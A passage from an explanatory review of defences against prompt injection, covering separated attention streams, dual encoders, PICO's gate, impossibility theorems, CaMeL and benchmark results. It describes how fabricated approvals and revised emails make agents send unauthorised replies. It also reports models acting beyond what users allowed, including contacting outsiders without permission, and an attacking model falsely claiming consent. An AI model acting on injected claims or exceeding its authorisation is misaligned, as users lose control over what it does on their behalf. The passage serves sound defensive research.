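Su and colleagues argue that malicious user tokens "structurally cannot override system-level instructions" in their design. The 42% success rate contradicts this, as does the mask, which lets every stream attend to the others. Su and colleagues leave one-way links and partial isolation to future work.

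A larger model in the same study, Qwen3.5-27B, already has some isolation between streams. Some of its layers use linear attention, and there Su and colleagues gave each stream its own running state, so information can cross between streams only in the softmax layers. This could be useful for defence, because attention gates can't reach the linear layers. But the model received all outside input in one stream, and the researchers tested whether an observer could follow its reasoning, not whether it resisted injections.

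### Two encoders and one decoder

A *dual-encoder* design would separate instructions from content more completely. The original transformer for translation had an *encoder* that processed the source sentence and a *decoder* that wrote the translation. The decoder gathered information from the encoder's vectors through *cross-attention*. The new design would have one encoder for authorised instructions, another with its own weights for content, and a single decoder for the reply. In each decoder layer, some cross-attention heads would attend only to the instruction encoder and others only to the content encoder.

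Every head has its own softmax, so the instruction and the email would no longer share a denominator. Together, the two kinds of head would add

output = A × Σ(j in I) αⱼvⱼ + B × Σ(k in C) βₖvₖ

to the residual stream. The α weights sum to one over the instruction tokens I, and the β weights sum to one over the content tokens C. A and B are learned matrices that turn the heads' results into residual stream vectors.

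In the earlier example with one shared head, "Summarise" lost attention when the email grew longer or "invoice" became more salient. With separate heads, "Summarise" would keep all the attention of the instruction head in both cases, because that example has no other instruction token. The email could still outweigh the instruction if the content heads wrote larger vectors. Its length alone would give it no advantage, because an average of 10,000 value vectors is never larger than the largest of them.

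This would remove the direct competition for attention, but the model could still treat content as an instruction. The supplier's command couldn't change any vector in the instruction encoder, but the content encoder might represent it as an order. The content heads would then carry that representation to the decoder, and nothing in the architecture stops the decoder from acting on it.

Training would have to teach the model to follow commands only when they arrive through the instruction encoder. Developers could reward the model for following a command from that encoder and penalise it for following the same command from the content encoder. Since each encoder has its own weights, the instruction encoder could learn to represent a command as something to follow, and the content encoder could learn to represent it as something to report. It's unclear how reliably this would work for commands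 unlike those in training.

Zhang and colleagues want their defence to let external text influence the output, but not as an instruction. That aim also fits this design, but separate encoders can't enforce the distinction by themselves, because a good summary may have to mention the supplier's command.

The command can also reach the decoder through the reply. Once the decoder has written about the command, later words can attend to those earlier words, which already mix information from both sources. The model would therefore also need to learn not to follow instructions in its own output. This could interfere with step-by-step reasoning, where a model writes a plan and then carries it out.

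### PICO's gate between two branches

Goertzel and Yibelo (2025), in *PICO*, propose a similar design with an additional gate. One branch encodes the trusted system prompt S, the other encodes the untrusted user input U, and the gate mixes the results:

F = α × E_S(S) + (1 − α) × E_U(U)

Here E_S and E_U are the outputs of the two branches, and α is now the gate's value, between 0 and 1, instead of an attention weight. The decoder cross-attends to each branch and combines the results in the same proportions.

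The system branch has frozen weights, so further training can't change how it represents the prompt. Keeping an email out of that branch protects the prompt from the email. Freezing the weights doesn't add to this protection, since a deployed model's weights normally stay the same anyway.

The gate takes the highest of three scores. One comes from a basic learned gate, one from a component trained to recognise attacks, and one from a *knowledge graph*, a database of facts about cybersecurity and how they relate. A score near 1 from any of them makes the decoder rely almost entirely on the system prompt.

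The gate applies to the whole email, so it can't remove the supplier's command and keep the invoice details. If the attack detector recognises the command and raises α to 0.99, the email's representation enters the mixture at only 1% strength. The command should then have little effect, but the model also loses nearly all the invoice details it needs for the summary. If the detector misses the command and α stays at 0.2, both the command and the invoice details enter at 80% strength.

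Goertzel and Yibelo prove that the gate can keep F close to the system prompt's representation. If the two branches' outputs are never more than G apart, then

distance between F and E_S(S) ≤ (1 − α) × G

This distance stays below a chosen limit ε if α is at least 1 − ε/G for every attack. The theorem assumes that the gate reaches this value, but getting it to do so is the hard part of building the defence. A second theorem assumes only that the detectors give a high enough score with some probability, and the guarantee then holds with at least that probability. Neither theorem guarantees protection against an attack that the detectors miss.

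The gate also brings back the competition that separate branches had removed, because the weights α and 1 − α add up to one. For harmless input, Goertzel and Yibelo prove that a low α keeps F close to the user's input, and they treat this as preserving usefulness. But a low α also weakens the developer's instruction. At α = 0.2, a developer's request for a two-sentence answer enters the mixture at a fifth of its strength.

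They expect combining several signals to avoid false alarms, but taking the highest score causes more of them, because any one signal can close the gate. If each of three signals independently raised a false alarm on 2% of harmless emails, the gate would close on nearly 6% of them.

PICO's case studies are hypothetical, and Goertzel and Yibelo leave testing to future work. No one seems to have published tests of a dual-encoder defence either. The 2026 designs that researchers have built and tested on existing models, including those of Zhang and colleagues and *Heads of Security*, keep instructions and content in one sequence.

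### The costs of separation

Adding streams takes fairly little training because they share the weights of an existing model. The security models needed three passes through the training data on four GPUs. But conversations in which people read and write at the same time are rare, so Su and colleagues used other language models to convert ordinary examples into streams. They also used a model to check that no reply used words that hadn't yet arrived.

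Most current language models have only a decoder, without separate encoders or cross-attention. A dual-encoder design would have to add both, which would probably take much more training. Goertzel and Yibelo consider training from scratch the best option for PICO. Their alternative, which takes less compute, is to copy a pretrained model, freeze the lower layers of the copy for the system prompt, and fine-tune the upper layers or small add-on modules in the original for user input. The gate and the changes to the decoder would still need training.

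The two approaches would also differ in memory use and speed. Two encoders and a decoder of similar size would need roughly three times as much memory for weights as one of them alone. Computation might not grow as much, since each input token would pass through only one encoder. Streams add little time to each step, because memory access, rather than arithmetic, usually limits the speed of text generation. Su and colleagues added a stream that checked the 4B model's solutions to a set of logic problems as it wrote them. This cut the total delay by 41% compared with checking afterwards, with about the same accuracy.

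Isolation can also make ordinary requests harder to interpret. Suppose the user provides an email and says, "Tell her we'll pay on Friday." An isolated instruction encoder can't resolve "her" because the name appears only in the email, so the decoder would have to connect the pronoun to the name. The content encoder would also have to process the whole email without access to the user's request.

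A one-way link would solve the second problem by letting email tokens attend to the instruction but not the reverse. The causal mask already does this in an ordinary prompt that puts the instruction first. The main security benefit of a dual-encoder design over such a prompt would therefore come from its separate attention heads and weights, not from protecting the instruction's vectors.

Applications often have more than two levels of authority. PICO puts everything from the user into the untrusted branch, so if a user pastes an email below a question, a gate that suppresses the email also suppresses the question. A dual-encoder design could put the developer's and the user's instructions in the same encoder, but the model would then have to learn which takes priority. Streams handle additional sources more easily, since each new stream needs only its own embedding and position counter.

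## What separating instructions from content can guarantee

A useful summary of an email has to draw on the email, so an application can't isolate the whole reply from it. A more realistic aim is to let the email affect the summary's content but not the assistant's actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file. Pant and colleagues argue that a standard transformer can't guarantee even a limited form of this separation.

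### The inseparability theorem

The theorem concerns a model's *control-authoritative* outputs, which are its decisions to refuse a request, call a tool, apply a policy or write to memory. Pant and colleagues require these decisions to have a property called *Semantic-Faithful Control*. The decisions may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on how it is written. If U and U′ are two untrusted texts with the same meaning, then for every trusted instruction S,

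D(S, U) = D(S, U′)

where D gives the probability of each decision. A model may refuse a dangerous request, for example, but it must be equally likely to refuse the same request with odd spelling or a meaningless string at the end.

The proof begins with the problem of guessing a token's source from its vector. Trusted and untrusted tokens each produce some distribution of vectors. The *total variation distance* (TV) between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of vectors. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When both sources are equally common, the best strategy is to choose the source more likely to produce the observed vector, and the remaining error is

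error = ½(1 − TV)

With a distance of 0.9, the distributions overlap by 0.1, so even the best guesser has an error rate of 0.05, or one token in 20.

For ordinary token embeddings, the distance must be below 1, because a word has the same embedding whoever writes it. Depending on the tokenizer, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in a sample of user messages. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions also overlap for vectors deeper in the model.

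The next step of the proof concerns attention, which carries information from untrusted text into the vectors the model uses to make decisions. The model therefore has to learn which effects of that text to disregard.

The last part of the proof concerns the limits of training. A request can be paraphrased, translated, written with unusual characters or combined with added strings. Training covers only some of the enormous number of possible forms, and a model that handles those correctly may still fail on others. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control, and that perfect prevention of prompt injection is therefore impossible.

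### What the proof establishes

The proof's final step, from "training can't guarantee that the two decisions match" to "the two decisions don't match", is invalid. Similarly, a model trained on a finite number of sums may or may not add new numbers correctly, and the size of its training set doesn't determine which.

A simple counterexample to the theorem is a transformer whose weights make it give the same control decisions whatever it reads, while its ordinary text still depends on the email. It has shared embeddings and attends to untrusted content, yet its decisions never depend on how that content is written, which is the property the theorem rules out. Such a model would be nearly useless as an agent.

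The argument does support a weaker conclusion, that good behaviour on examples can't prove good behaviour on every input. This is true of almost any learned system, with or without attention. Analysing the model's weights could in principle provide a proof, but Shi and colleagues note that formal worst-case guarantees for machine learning currently exist only for small models in toy settings.

Semantic-Faithful Control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeyed the supplier's command however it was worded would satisfy it perfectly, while refusing misspelt requests slightly more often would violate it, even if the model ignored every injection. So even a flawless proof of the theorem would not settle whether a model could resist every injection.

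The property fails in current models. Jailbreak suffixes can turn a refusal into compliance without adding anything meaningful to the request. The behavioural test by Pant and colleagues is weaker evidence of this. They tried five attack techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused every time. The length and wording of the refusals changed, which Pant and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly a violation.

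### Whether a reliable role mark would change the result

The conclusion depends less on the error in guessing a token's source than that error's place in the proof suggests, because the argument about finite training would apply equally to a model that knew every token's source.

Because a vocabulary is finite, adding almost any role embedding to the content tokens gives each one an input vector that no instruction token has. At the input, the distance becomes 1 and the error becomes 0. But the ASIDE tests showed that a model can represent every token's role perfectly and still obey many injections.

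Pant and colleagues call for separating instructions from content with a mark that outsiders can't forge and that survives unchanged through every layer. They cite ASIDE as an example. An email's author can't forge ASIDE's rotation, but Zverev and colleagues found that later layers compensate for much of it. Even a permanent mark wouldn't guarantee that the model makes the same decision however the text is worded.

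Even without role embeddings, the error for one token is a poor estimate of the error for a passage. If ten tokens gave independent evidence about a shared source, each with a distance of 0.9, the error would be at most about 0.01%. But real tokens aren't independent, and an attacker can choose words that resemble an instruction. Pant and colleagues cover such attacks in a separate bound, which assumes the attacker picks the text that minimizes the distance.

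Their evidence for overlap in deeper layers is also limited. They measured the maximum mean discrepancy between the average vectors of system prompts and user messages in Llama 3.1 8B. It rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 near the output. This measure can be below its maximum even for distributions that never overlap, so the figures don't establish that the source is ambiguous. The system prompts and user messages also differ in subject and style, so part of the measured difference isn't due to their roles.

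### Designs outside the theorem

The theorem excludes three kinds of design because they can keep untrusted text away from the decision itself:

- **Disjoint encoders** process instructions and content separately and let them interact only through a restricted interface.
- **Typed attention or hard masks** prevent the vectors that determine a decision from attending to untrusted tokens.
- **External policy engines** leave permission for an action to a program outside the model.

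If untrusted text can't reach a decision, the model doesn't have to learn to ignore the text's wording. This guarantee holds only if the design closes every path from the text to the decision. Untrusted text can still influence a dual-encoder model whose decoder reads both encoders and then chooses tool calls. It can also influence models with separate streams that share a softmax, or with learned gates that never fully close.

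Imperfect defences can still be useful, as Pant and colleagues point out. They compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which data written to a computer's memory ends up running as code. Engineers contained that problem over about three decades with many partial measures. Attackers found ways around several of them, but the measures together made attacks much harder.

Suppose a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 0.5% per attempt. An attacker then needs 200 attempts on average instead of two. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts still has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The defence's value therefore depends on how many attempts the application allows and how much damage one success can do.

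### When there is no command to detect

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even a perfect role mark would show only where a claim came from, not whether it is true. For example, an email may ask for a travel refund and state that the department head has approved it. The statement is not a command, and whether the assistant should act on it depends on whether the department head really approved the refund.

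Some tasks require an agent to act on instructions in content, such as a manual's setup steps or a colleague's requests, so a defence can't make the agent ignore all of them.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases using *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the conditions for sharing it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to any action an agent takes. An attacker can then succeed by misrepresenting one of these five things to the agent, such as who made a request or whether the user agreed to it.

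Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent, even after it has made every check available to it. In one, the refund is legitimate. In the other, an attacker has fabricated the approval. The agent must pay with the same probability p in both, so

chance of paying the attacker + chance of blocking the genuine refund = p + (1 − p) = 1

An agent that pays 30% of the time falls for 30% of these attacks and blocks 70% of the genuine requests. These two error rates add up to 100%, and neither greater intelligence nor a different architecture can change that total while the evidence stays the same.

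But the result applies only if such a pair of situations exists, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. If the assistant can look up the approval in a trusted record, the situations no longer look the same. The equation also treats the two errors as equally important, though they often aren't. For a large payment, a developer might accept a p of zero and have the assistant ask a person.

### Tests with false or missing authority

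To test contextual judgement, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, and the other was neutral. The user either asked only for a summary or allowed replies. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

| User's request | Email | Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
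| Summary only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only | Claims permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies allowed | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies allowed | Claims permission | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign's training is meant to stop models from following instructions in data, but it made unauthorised replies much more common. The false claim raised the rate by only 3–4 percentage points in each model. Most of these replies occurred because the models went beyond the limits of the user's request rather than because of the claim.

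Two injection classifiers performed close to chance at distinguishing the emails, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. This is largely because their only input was the email, which can't show what the user authorised.

A stronger attack used one model to revise the emails repeatedly. The target was an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised any replies. The original emails made the assistant send a reply in 0.67% of cases, while the revised emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Without further changes, the best revised emails also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

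The most effective emails contained fabricated evidence that the user had given permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated this evidence as the user's own instruction, although it had attributed a plainer claim to a third party. This looks a lot like role confusion. A model that kept track of the source would have treated the permission as a claim made in the email, so better separation might have prevented some of these failures.

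Attacks that relied on persuasion would be a cleaner test of the theory. They succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-5.2 but rarely against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even in these attacks, the attacking model sometimes broke its own rules by falsely claiming that the user had consented.

Another experiment tested 100 scenarios with no attacker. In each, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do an internal task, which the user had authorised, and to contact someone outside the organisation, which the user had not. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

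Labelling the whole email as content wouldn't solve this problem, because the email contains two requests from the colleague, and the assistant has to act on one and decline the other.

Despite these results, separation can stop plain commands from a web page, where nothing in the content should have authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept separation for simple tasks and propose combining a model that reasons about context with a system that checks its claims against reliable records.

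Shi and colleagues also argue for several layers of defence, and their tests on Gemini show how much a second layer can add. Training on attacks made Gemini 2.5 more resistant overall, but one adaptive method still succeeded 94.6% of the time in a calendar task. Adding a warning after the untrusted text cut this to 6.2%. The same warning reduced the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which lacked the extra training, so the warning probably provided most of the protection. But it included an instruction not to reveal private information, which would also block some disclosures that users want.

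### Moving decisions outside the model

CaMeL enforces its rules in ordinary software, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising an injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the supplier's latest email and send the summary to Priya in accounts. Following the descriptions in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the system would work like this:

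1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short Python program. The program fetches the email, obtains a summary and sends it to Priya.
2. A second, *quarantined* model reads the email and writes the summary. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against security rules.

A command in the email can still corrupt the summary, so Priya might receive a false invoice total. But it can't add a tool call or change the recipient, because the planning model wrote those parts without seeing the email. CaMeL limits what untrusted text can make the assistant do, but doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

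The protection is weaker when an action depends on information from the email. If the user asks the assistant to pay the account named on the invoice, the account number must come from the supplier. The interpreter can label that number as untrusted and block the payment or ask the user, but the label doesn't show whether the number is genuine. If the plan is to forward the email only if it is a complaint, the email's author can also influence whether it is forwarded.

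*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains how checks on individual calls add protection to an ordinary sandbox, which restricts the resources a program can use. A sandbox that permits email still allows an injected prompt to send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message based on where its contents came from. According to the same paper, however, Python's exceptions and flexible data types make programs hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information can flow.

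According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. It completed no AgentDyn tasks, which fits the argument from contextual integrity, because a planner that never receives a necessary instruction can't include it in the plan.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL will reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code. Those improvements should help when the steps can be predicted from the user's request. If a task's next step appears only in a document, the system would need a way to approve that step, such as asking the user.

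### How well deployed models resist injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios involving tools, code and computer use. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

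Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the success rates are averages over participants with very different skill, and an attack that worked but wasn't concealed could count as a failure. A skilled attacker who didn't care about concealment might succeed more often than the average participant did.

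Newer models resist these attacks better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 attacks from earlier rounds of the same competition series. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, 8.5% would correspond to a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt. The average rate per attempt would be higher if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios.

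These attacks predate GPT-6 Astra, so the result doesn't show how the model would fare against people who adapted their attacks to it. In OpenAI's automated tests of indirect injection, the share of failed defences fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model using the same general method of automated attack, so this test may be easier for it than an unfamiliar one.

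In another test, agents found a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The evidence on Anthropic's models is less consistent. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the model and its safeguards as less effective at blocking injections. Both can be true, because Mythos 5 did better than one earlier Anthropic model but worse than another on separate coding and computer-use tests.

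The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to indirect injection improved in the next version. It also identifies a relative weakness in Mythos 5.1, which is accepting claims of authorisation that it can't verify. Some of those claims may have come from users rather than documents or emails, but a fabricated approval in an email would exploit the same weakness.
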